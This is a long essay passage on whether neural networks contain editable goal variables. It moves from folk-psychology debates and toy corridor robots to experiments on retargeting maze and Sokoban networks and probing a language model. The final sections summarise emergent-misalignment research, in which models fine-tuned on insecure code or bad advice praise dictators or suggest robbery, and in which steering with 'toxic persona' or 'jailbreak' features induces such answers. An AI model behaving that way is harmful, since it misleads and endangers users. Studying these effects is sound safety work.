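Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that we ordinarily treat beliefs and desires as separate internal causes but denies that this commits us to any view about what they are made of. She compares them with the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists can say that this gene causes the disease even if biochemists see nothing special about the complicated structure that realises it. Similarly, a desire could cause an action even if it is scattered across the brain in a way that looks arbitrary to a neuroscientist. Egan adds that children can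 competently attribute beliefs and desires by the age of six, and there is no evidence that they have any views about how these states are realised.

Egan is not a behaviourist. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a human being because Martian scientists control its limbs and voice remotely. The robot may have no beliefs or desires of its own, because the causes of its behaviour are outside it.

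In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan argues that Network A threatens common sense only if common sense requires machinery that is itself divided into separate, meaningful parts, which nobody has shown. If common sense requires only some machinery that implements beliefs and desires, Network A might be that machinery. Introspection doesn't help to show that separate parts are required. Bogdan reports that his own spontaneous thinking seems to consist mostly of anarchic associations, which would favour the networks if treated as evidence about architecture.

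Stich later came to doubt that a theory's being false shows that the things it describes don't exist. Early astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that those planets don't exist. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich suggests that the question of whether beliefs and desires exist probably has no determinate answer.

These replies let us keep saying that Alice wants to send e-mail, but they give us no way to tell, by looking inside her, whether that desire was why she went to the office. Someone inspecting an AI system cares much more about whether a desire caused an action than about whether "desire" is the right word.

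### Groups of activations

The philosopher Andy Clark agreed that science would discover unfamiliar kinds of representation, but in *Dealing in Futures* he denied that this counts against everyday psychology. He looked for meaning in the activations of the hidden units rather than in individual weights, because networks with very different weights can still sort their inputs into similar groups. To find these groups, a researcher gives a trained network many inputs, records the hidden activations for each, and puts together the inputs with the most similar activations.

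Such groups can look meaningful even though the network may only be passing on groupings already present in its input. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, describes how this kind of analysis once seemed to link symbols with networks, and reconsiders it in the light of later work by Finch and Chater on linguistic categories. Network A would be a good place to check whether a grouping came from the input, because its codes for dogs, cats and fish each differ from the other two in four of the eight digits. If "Cats have legs" produced hidden activations closer to those for "Dogs have legs" than to those for "Fish have legs", the codes could not explain it, and the network would have learned that cats are more like dogs than like fish.

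Ramsey and colleagues had already objected that activations don't last as beliefs do. "Dogs have fur" gives the four hidden units of Network A the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, but only while that sentence is the input. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they seldom think about it. Network A does have a lasting disposition to produce those values. But it has many such dispositions, all of which depend on the same weights, and Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to say that one of them played a causal role in a given case and another did not.

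The objection about time is weaker for a goal that a system is pursuing now. A language model needs to keep track of an instruction only while carrying it out, and the relevant activations can last that long or be computed again from the text. But a tendency that shows up in every conversation has to come from the weights.

In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of one of Clark's books, Stich (1994) asks when a network's activations begin to represent a pattern, given that they change gradually during training. If they represent it better as the network becomes more accurate, representation comes in degrees, which it does not on Fodor's theory. It is also unclear when the network would count as misrepresenting something. These questions are easier to answer once we know what the rest of the network does with the activations.

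### Which desire did the work

Clark also proposed a way to identify causes without finding separate parts. A belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and calls an ambulance. She wouldn't have called if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she still would have if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. So her belief about the crash caused the call and her belief about cats didn't, however thoroughly her brain mixes the two.

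Stich replied with the case of Inspector Clouseau, who knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on the train. Suppose Clouseau thinks only about the train and concludes that the butler is lying. If he hadn't known about the train, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. The test fails for Alice in the same way. If removing a belief or desire changes the outcome, the test reliably shows that it was a cause, but if nothing changes, it may still have been a cause, because another belief or desire could have taken its place.

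Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attacked the argument about networks more directly. They took it to rest on the assumption that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, everything else they encode is active too, and they built a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple network whose representations are distributed but can still be added or deleted one at a time. Two neurons are enough to show that something can be both distributed and separable, though a sceptic may suspect that the two properties exclude each other.

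### A target spread over two neurons

Imagine a robot that works in a corridor with 11 stations, numbered 0 to 10. It has to keep track of its target station, *g*, and its battery charge, *b*, and it has two neurons for the purpose:

*n*<sub>1</sub> = *g* + *b*

*n*<sub>2</sub> = *g* − *b*

When the target is station 6 and the charge is 2, the activations are 8 and 4. Both activations change whenever the target or the charge changes, so neither neuron represents the target alone. Switching off the first neuron changes the robot's target to 2 and its battery reading to −2. Someone who studied the neurons one at a time could reasonably report that each one encodes both the target and the charge.

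But the target is always half the sum of the two activations, and the charge is half the difference. On a graph with one neuron's activation on each axis, the target increases along the diagonal where both activations rise equally, and the charge increases along the perpendicular diagonal. The target is therefore a single direction in activation space, although it involves every neuron. If the researcher subtracts 3 from both activations, leaving 5 and 1, the target becomes station 3 and the charge is still 2. She can also change the target or the charge alone to find out which one is making the robot turn left. Ramsey and colleagues thought such questions made no sense for a network that mixes its information.

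Two neurons have room for only two independent directions. Three directions can be placed 120 degrees apart on the graph, but moving one unit along any of them lowers the readings on the other two by half a unit. Network A's four hidden units have room for four independent directions, far fewer than its sixteen facts. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for thousands of independent directions, and for many more if they can interfere slightly.

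Network A may also store its answers more separately than its weights suggest. It has 73 adjustable numbers and only 16 trained answers, so some combination of small changes would probably shift one answer and leave the other 15 almost unchanged. Those changes would be spread across the whole network, and nobody would find them by inspection. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they couldn't rule out a hidden way of encoding facts separately, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that such an encoding was likely.

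Removing a belief takes more than changing one answer, however. Somebody who stops believing that dogs have fur should also stop expecting dog hair on the sofa. Likewise, changing a system's real goal should affect what it does in many different situations.

### A robot with no target inside it

A second robot in the same corridor could have a separate rule for each station, so that it goes right at stations 0 to 5, stays at station 6, and goes left at stations 7 to 10. It has the same policy as the first robot when the first robot's target is 6. But no quantity inside it stands for the target, and each rule responds only to its own station.

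To send this robot to station 3, the researcher has to change four rules, so that it stays at 3 and goes left from 4, 5 and 6. If she changes only the rule for station 5, a robot coming from the left will shuttle between 4 and 5 forever, while one coming from the right will still stop at 6.

Each of the second robot's rules is in one place and easy to find, but the rules have no shared target. The first robot does contain a target, spread over all its neurons. So how widely a goal is spread doesn't determine whether the system contains a goal variable.

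Retargeting tests whether a system has a shared goal variable. It has one if a single internal change redirects its behaviour coherently across many contexts and leaves its other abilities intact. The researcher has to make the same change in every context, and the new behaviour has to serve the new target in situations she did not use to find the change. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness could help to check this, since the changed system should score about as high for the new target as it did for the old one before the change.

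Someone could edit four rules at once and call that "one change", but she would first have to know the right move at every affected station. With the first robot, she only has to choose a new number, and the change works even at stations she has never thought about. The difference is small in a corridor but very large in a city with 10,000 junctions. By Dennett's standard for a real pattern, applied here to an intervention, a goal variable exists if the description of the change is much shorter than a list of the resulting changes in behaviour.

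### What success and failure would show

A successful retargeting shows that a quantity inside the system controls which target it pursues, at least in the situations tested. The researcher can then read that quantity before the system acts and predict where it will go. But she can't conclude that the system has no other goals. The first robot might also have a rule that sends it to a charger whenever the battery falls below 1, and she would never see that rule operate if she always kept the battery full.

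She also can't conclude that the system was using the quantity before she interfered. Egan's Martians could redirect their robot in every context by changing their plans, but this wouldn't show that the robot had goals of its own. A large enough change to a network's activations might work like the Martians' radio, by overriding the usual causes of behaviour. A good check is to give the system a new instruction, without altering the quantity directly, and see whether the quantity changes to match.

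Failure is harder to interpret. The robot with separate rules fails, as it should, because it has no target to change. But suppose a third robot keeps three copies of its target, all set to 6, and acts on the middle value. If the researcher changes one copy to 3, the middle value is still 6 and the robot behaves as before. The same thing happens if she restores that copy and changes either of the others. She might conclude that none of the copies has anything to do with the target, even though changing any two to 3 would have sent the robot to station 3. This is the same problem Stich raised against Clark, with the extra copies corresponding to the closed hotel. If the robot used the average instead, changing one copy to 3 would send it to station 5, which would give her some evidence that the copy mattered.

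Redundancy is hard to rule out by testing every combination of components, since even 100 components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A better approach is to find every place that carries the same information about the target and change them all in the same way. If replacing "6" with "3" in all of them redirects the system in every situation, the goal was stored in several copies. If only a long list of separate edits works, the system probably has no shared variable, though the researcher may have missed a copy or described the target in terms that don't match how the network represents it.

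A trained network may fall between these two cases. One variable might control its behaviour in many contexts while separate rules govern the rest. Changing that variable could then redirect the system some of the time, as happened with a network that researchers trained to find cheese in mazes.

### Bottom-up and top-down interpretability

Much recent interpretability research can be seen as a search for the hidden encoding that Ramsey and colleagues thought unlikely. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by identifying its features and circuits and working out how they fit together. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that this is the wrong way to study a large model, because its behaviour emerges from a vast number of interactions and an explanation short enough for a person to understand will probably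 leave out too much. They point to several methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. They recommend starting with large-scale patterns instead, as meteorologists and psychologists do.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still favour looking inside the network, through an approach called representation engineering. Researchers look for patterns of activation across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then use them to monitor or control the model. These patterns are larger versions of the two-neuron example. Their argument is therefore a reason not to study a network neuron by neuron or circuit by circuit, but it doesn't rule out that a goal spread across many neurons could be a single direction. Researchers have found directions in language models that correspond to character traits.

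The argument from complexity is persuasive about explaining a whole model but less so about finding one quantity in it. Someone who knows about the chess program's mobility number, for example, can predict or prevent early queen moves while ignoring most of the other code. A defender of mechanistic work can also reply that the top-down approach needs some of the mechanistic analysis it is meant to replace. A common way to find a direction for honesty is to compare a model's activations when it tells the truth with its activations when it lies. The difference might reflect honesty, confidence or the wording of the prompts. Retargeting in new contexts helps to tell these apart, and so does finding out which parts of the network compute the quantity and which parts use it.

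Disappointing results are weak evidence either way, because existing tools might be missing goal variables that exist, or there might be few to find. Neither a top-down nor a bottom-up researcher would find the target represented in the robot with separate rules, since it has no pattern of activation for its target at any scale.

### Chalmers's thought log

Finding a feature also falls short of finding a goal. A feature that represents being shut down might be active because a model expects to be shut down, wants to avoid it, or is summarising a novel about a robot. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should aim to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. He challenges them to build a "thought logging" system, which would record an AI's relevant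 attitudes as they change over time.

Chalmers thinks current methods each provide only part of this. A probe can test for a proposition, but a researcher has to think of the proposition first. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features with only a few active at once, tend to find concepts rather than whole propositions. A model's written reasoning contains whole propositions, but the model may not be acting on them.

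Chalmers also draws on the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings without knowing any of them in advance. He wants interpreters of AI systems to use facts about internal computation as well as behaviour. This gives them more evidence than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knew only the policy.

The corridor robots show why an interpreter needs to look at both a robot's internals and its behaviour. If she looks only at the first robot's neurons, she can find a quantity equal to 6, but she can't tell whether station 6 is a place to reach or avoid. She can learn that from the robot's movements or from the circuit that turns the quantity into movements. If she looks only at behaviour, she can't distinguish the first robot from the one with separate rules. The description "wants to reach station 6" would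 correctly predict every move of both robots, but only the first could be sent somewhere else by changing one quantity.

A log also can't list every attitude. Network A would classify "Cats have legs" as true although it wasn't trained on that sentence, and a large model would do the same for an unlimited number of similar sentences. Chalmers sensibly asks only for the relevant attitudes, but a log might then omit a goal that becomes relevant only in circumstances that haven't arisen yet. Listing both of Alice's desires also wouldn't show which one made her go to the office. An interpreter would have to trace what happened on that occasion, or remove each desire in turn while preventing the other from taking over.

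## Shard theory and the network that learned to solve mazes

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of human values. In shard theory, the basic fact about motivation is that it depends on context. Alice, for example, might care more about e-mail when she passes a computer, and more about her assistant when she hears a voice in the corridor, whereas we ordinarily think of these two desires as standing facts about her.

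Pope and Turner start from reinforcement learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers her brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. Similar thoughts then become more likely in similar situations. After enough smiles, she has a learned computation that pushes her decisions towards the friend whenever something activates it. Pope and Turner call this a shard, and on their theory a value is an influence of this kind. Because the reward strengthened thoughts about her friend, she ends up caring about her friend and need not come to want the reward itself.

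Shards can grow more sophisticated as a person learns more about the world. In another of Pope and Turner's examples, a baby who enjoys juice learns to grab a pouch in front of her, and later to go looking for one. They describe her juice shard as "bidding" for plans that she expects to lead to juice. A bid only influences the decision, so a shard need not be an agent with plans of its own.

Suppose the baby grows into a child with a second shard, for playing with a friend. She knows that there is juice in the fridge and that her friend is in the garden, and both are equally close. The numbers are invented:

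| What she sees and hears | Bid for juice | Bid for friend | Where she goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge open, garden quiet | 3 | 1 | Fridge |
| Fridge open, friend laughing | 3 | 2 | Fridge |
| Fridge shut, friend laughing | 1 | 2 | Garden |

The same two outcomes are available each time, so no fixed ranking of juice and company predicts all three choices. An observer could still attribute a single goal to her by ranking juice she can see separately from juice she can't, but that goal would mostly be a list of contexts.

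Dennett could treat the table as a pattern in the child's behaviour and leave its causes to brain science. Pope and Turner further claim that a separate computation produces each column of bids. If so, somebody could in principle find the juice shard and switch it off, and the child would then go to the garden in all three situations. If she instead had one rule for each row, like the corridor robot with a rule for each station, there would be no juice shard to find. No separate computation corresponds to what she wants overall, because that is only the combined effect of the bids. This helps explain how Pope could later defend goal reductionism with Belrose, since a shard can be a real mechanism even if "her goal" is only a summary.

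Pope and Turner meant the theory to cover AI systems as well. The host of AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, introduced Pope by describing the theory as a perspective on alignment that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the theory to reinforcement-learning agents in general.

### A mouse trained to find cheese in the corner

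Turner and several colleagues looked for shards in a network trained by Langosco and colleagues, whose video-game system had learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Langosco's group had trained 15 networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They always put the cheese in a region at the top right corner, which ranged from one square for the first network to 15 by 15 for the last. Turner's group mainly studied the network with the 5-by-5 region (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*).

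That network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and either moves the mouse one square or leaves it in place. During training, reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. A mouse that always went to the cheese would therefore have done perfectly, while one that went to the corner would often have missed it.

When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the top right and sometimes did neither. The team's longer account, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes a maze in which the mouse was three squares from the cheese but headed for the corner.

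Mini and colleagues analysed 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a "decision square". The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting cheese would be right that often. Using three distances to make the prediction raised the accuracy to 82.4%. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was closer to the top right corner, and when it was closer to the decision square, whether measured in steps or in a straight line.

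The straight-line distance matters most for shard theory. An efficient planner would ignore it, because in a maze with walls only the number of steps matters. But if the sight of nearby cheese activates a shard, as the open fridge does for the child, the straight-line distance should affect the mouse's choice. The team predicted this effect and then found it, but the evidence is weak. The two distances from the decision square are closely correlated, and leaving out the straight-line one lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. In a comparison of 13 of the networks, the effect was in the predicted direction in nine, zero in three and in the opposite direction in one. The cheese's distance from the corner matters much more, since accuracy falls to 75.9% without it. That also fits shard theory, because cheese near the corner most resembles the cheese in training, but it would fit most other accounts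 of learning too.

### Eleven channels

About halfway through the network, 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that works as a rough map of the maze. The researchers looked through the channels and found 11 in which a patch of high activation moved whenever they moved the cheese.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers ran it on a second maze and copied the activations of those 11 channels into its run on the first. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect the mouse mainly by carrying the cheese's location, although 11% is too high for that to be all they carry.

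Another version of the test gave a less impressive result. Across every free square in 30 mazes, the mouse's move probabilities changed by an average of 1.26% when the second maze had its cheese at a random location and 0.88% when the location matched. If the channels carried only the location, the second figure should have been close to zero. Copying 11 other channels, picked at random, changed the probabilities by 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than they expected, but point out that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

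### How far they could redirect the mouse

The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to a high value at the place on the map where they wanted the mouse to go. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and targeted every square in turn. For each square, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are not success rates. If each correct move on a ten-step path has a probability of 0.695, the mouse has a chance of

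0.695<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.026

of walking the path without a wrong move or a pause, although it might still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the route to the top right were the hardest targets. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways that the researchers didn't find.

They also made a "cheese vector" by recording the activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese and taking the difference. If two activations were 1 and 3 with cheese and 0 and 2 without it, the vector would be (1, 1). Subtracting the vector from the activations at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Random changes of about the same size made its movements incoherent, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the network. But adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to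 go to the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner did make the mouse more likely to go there, while subtracting it made no difference.

This asymmetry suggests that the cheese vector doesn't control how much the mouse wants cheese. Subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. Subtracting the vector may have hidden the cheese from the mouse, while adding it had little effect because the mouse could already see the cheese.

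### Whether the channels hold a goal or a belief

The same doubt applies to the 11 channels. If somebody persuades a hungry man that a restaurant has moved, he will walk somewhere else, but he will still want the same thing. Perhaps the researchers changed only the network's representation of where the cheese was.

A shard theorist can reply that any motivation must consist of parts that aren't motivations. On this view, the mouse's desire for cheese is a computation that turns a location into moves, and the channels that supply the location are part of it. This seems right, and the longer account likewise describes the channels as inputs to goal-oriented circuits. But the edits changed where the mouse went, not what kind of thing it looked for. A single change that made the mouse seek a different object, wherever that object was and in any maze, would be stronger evidence of a goal variable.

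Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goal representations are redundant, distributed and retargetable. They are redundant because several channels encode the cheese's location, and distributed because the network doesn't depend on any one of them to pursue the cheese. They are retargetable because editing them redirects the mouse without further training, though only part of the time.

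These results count against the idea that the network stores its goal in a single slot. If it had such a slot, containing either "cheese" or "top right corner", the mouse should have gone for the same thing in every maze, and changing the contents should have fully redirected it. The results count equally against the claim that a network contains nothing goal-like. Changing one activation out of 32,768 often gave the mouse a new destination, which would be impossible if it followed a separate rule for each square.

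It is much less clear how far this generalises. The researchers looked inside one small network and found channels for the cheese but none for the corner. The network's design also helped them, because its channels stay lined up with the picture of the maze, so anyone looking at channel 55 can see it tracking the cheese. That visual check wouldn't work for an aim such as winning a user's approval, which has no location in a picture.

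### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

The mouse's network keeps no memory from one picture to the next. Later researchers studied networks with memory, trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks have three layers that each run three times before every move. They learn from reward alone, without a simulator for trying out moves in advance.

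In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a network that played on an 8-by-8 board. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if ever. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board, so the network seemed to have worked out its later moves. When the researchers made the player wait five steps before moving, the predictions improved meanwhile, as one would expect if the network was using the time to refine a plan.

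They then tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route, either for the player to take or for it to push a box along. The player normally chose the short one. Using the directions their probes had learned, the researchers marked the squares on the short route as "never" and marked the first step of the long one. The network had to fill in the rest. They counted a success when the player solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random directions of similar size.

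| Layer edited | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random direction | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success of the random directions varied enormously from one to the next, but they did worse on average in every layer.

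In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined another network of the same design and found they could read its plans without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the planned paths of the player and the boxes. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

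The researchers also worked out much of how the network builds a plan. Its weights extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. An obstacle produces negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. If a box could go two ways, the direction with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The main features of this process also appeared in four other networks they trained separately.

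Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found a "mesa-optimizer", a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for an AI system that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The network contains plans that help cause its behaviour. Its goal of getting boxes onto targets is less like a separate item and seems to lie in the weights that start paths at boxes and targets and connect them. The experiments changed the network's routes but did not give it a different goal.

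The network's preference for short routes is even harder to locate, because the path channels don't record how long a route is. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, and the player usually takes the shorter of two routes, so an observer would naturally say that the network wants to save steps. Paths grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually connects a box to a target before a long one does, and the network tends to choose whichever connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the player take the longer of two routes. The preference resembles the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early, although researchers can read this network's plans square by square.

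These results also show the limits of what shard theory can explain by itself. The competition between directions looks like bidding, but the directions are different ways of reaching the same end. Reinforcement alone produced both context-dependent influences on behaviour and an organised search for solutions.

### Whether shards would merge into one goal

Critics suspect that shards are only an early stage in the development of goals. *shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but that the theory doesn't address top-down influences on what people value. A commenter on the essay thinks the theory is correct about very basic reinforcement-learning systems but wonders whether larger systems that run for longer might develop higher-level goals.

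There is good reason to expect this, because competing shards waste effort. The child might set off for the garden, see the open fridge, turn back, hear laughter and turn round again. A more capable agent could notice this and decide on one policy for all such situations. People sometimes do something similar, as when someone who has eaten pork for decades becomes convinced that pigs are sentient and immediately gives it up. An agent that got good at this might combine all its shards into one explicit objective and pursue it everywhere. It would then have something like a goal slot, even though training had not initially given it one.

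Proponents reply that the shards would influence any merger. Merging is a plan like any other, and a shard bids against plans expected to lead to less of what it favours. The result should be a compromise that preserves much of what each shard promotes. The child, for example, could take her juice into the garden. Proponents can also point out that people who reflect a great deal still have many values, and often act out of habit instead of following their considered plans.

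This reply is more persuasive about what a merged goal would contain than about whether such a goal would form. It also assumes that every shard is active when the agent decides, but the goals a reflective agent settles on might depend on where it reflects. If the child plans her week in a quiet room, for example, the shard that responds to laughter may have little influence, and the compromise could neglect her friend.

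Critics could also be right that shards come to act like a single goal, but wrong that they merge into one inside the system. If the child always gave juice a weight of 3 and company a weight of 2, whatever she saw or heard, she would act as though she had a single goal. Two separate computations could still supply the weights, in which case someone looking inside her would find no single goal to edit. Neither the maze network nor the Sokoban networks can show whether shards tend to merge, because the maze network has no memory with which to detect its own inconsistency and the Sokoban networks learned a game with only one goal.

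## What has been found inside language models

The maze and Sokoban networks each learned one task from reward. A language model gets most of its tasks from a prompt, so researchers can tell it what to aim for and then look for that aim in its activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. They gave it square grids in plain text, with one symbol for each cell, and a prompt telling it to move an agent to the cell marked G in as few steps as possible. The model was given the whole grid and reasoned briefly in writing before each move.

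The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open rooms to mazes. The model took one of the best available moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

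### A key that opened nothing

In one variant, a locked door blocked the way to G, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached G in 98.9% of runs, and on average 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key. In another variant, two equally short paths led to G and one of them had a key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs, but should have done so in only about half if the key had no effect on its route.

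Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at some length how keys open doors. Either way, the model's behaviour didn't quite match the goal the researchers had specified. "It wants to reach G" predicts nearly every move, but "it wants to reach G and is drawn to keys" predicts slightly more.

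### What the probes recovered

The researchers also trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. Each probe received the activations and the coordinates of a square, and classified the square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, and its best result was 75.7%, on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time. The recovered maps were blurry and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the probe's best single guess was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

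After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of these maps fell from 75% to 60%, but a probe for plans predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5% before reasoning. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Before reasoning, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, about 75 times the rate for guessing.

On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but a wrong map will make some mistakes look right by chance. The model's moves also fit the real grid better than the map, with 86.9% optimal on the grid and 82.5% on the map. Allowing for several possible positions of the agent and the goal raised the map's score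 above the grid's, but also gave more moves a chance to count as right.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers copied in activations from runs in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying them at one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying them at every layer did. The activations at a single layer may still have mattered, because the model could have recovered the original information from other layers, like the robot with three copies of its target. The result from copying at every layer doesn't show much either, because replacing all the activations for the grid is much like giving the model a different grid, and replacing all of them just before it answers is much like giving it a different answer.

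These probes recovered the position of G, much as the channels in the maze network recorded the position of the cheese. The model needed this information to pursue its goal, but it would also have needed it to avoid G, so the probes had not found the goal itself. Because the prompt always told the model to go to G, these experiments couldn't distinguish a representation of G's position from a representation of the goal of reaching it. A researcher could distinguish them by keeping the grid the same and telling the model to reach G in some runs and avoid it in others. She would then look for a quantity inside the model that changed with the instruction, and check whether changing it directly made the model switch between approaching and avoiding G.

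### Narrow training that changes conduct everywhere

The grid experiments looked for a goal that the researchers had specified, whereas research on emergent misalignment began with a change that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o by training it further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes.

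Training on bad advice can have the same effect as training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

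How often this happens depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's group found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but in 6% on a set of 48. The purpose of the training examples also seems to matter, since the effect largely disappeared when Betley's group presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

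In emergent misalignment, training on one topic changes a model's behaviour on many others. This seems to support the view that motivation belongs to the whole policy, but such a broad change could still have a compact basis inside the model, and several groups have looked for one.

### Directions that turn misalignment up and down

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations in GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 that had increased the most. They then steered the original model with each feature by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations, and recorded how often the answers were misaligned. They selected the ten features with the strongest effects, using steering strengths that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less.

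The most powerful feature, named "toxic persona", is most active on text by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation had also increased more in every misaligned model examined than in any aligned one.

Wang and colleagues propose that a language model learns to imitate many characters during its original training. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, and these characters also behave badly on other topics.

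Two other groups found broad controls by different methods, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises both. One group, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, computed "persona vectors" by subtracting a model's activations when it was told to be kind from its activations when it was told to be evil. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the model's persona broadly, which could explain emergent misalignment.

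Soligo and colleagues compared a misaligned model's average activations on its misaligned answers with those on its aligned answers. Adding the difference to an ordinary model made it misaligned, and removing that direction from several misaligned models made them better behaved. Models fine-tuned on different data also gave similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.)

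### What later studies found

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated much of the OpenAI work on four smaller models with published weights. They chose 126 candidate features based on descriptions of the text that activates them, and steering with 25 of these caused coherent misaligned answers. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature for harmful "jailbreak" characters made 62% of answers misaligned (149 of 240, with 30 answers to each of eight questions), compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In three of the models, they also steered with random features from among those that fine-tuning had changed most. Even at the most effective steering strengths, these produced misaligned answers no more than 0.2% of the time on average, so disturbing the network is not generally enough to cause misalignment.

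Nadaf looked for a control that existed before the fine-tuning. He had the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once with the same speaker described as cautious. For each of four topics, he used the difference in the model's activations to find a small set of directions, called a subspace. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where random ones would overlap by less than 0.001. When he added the shared directions to the original model, as many as 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

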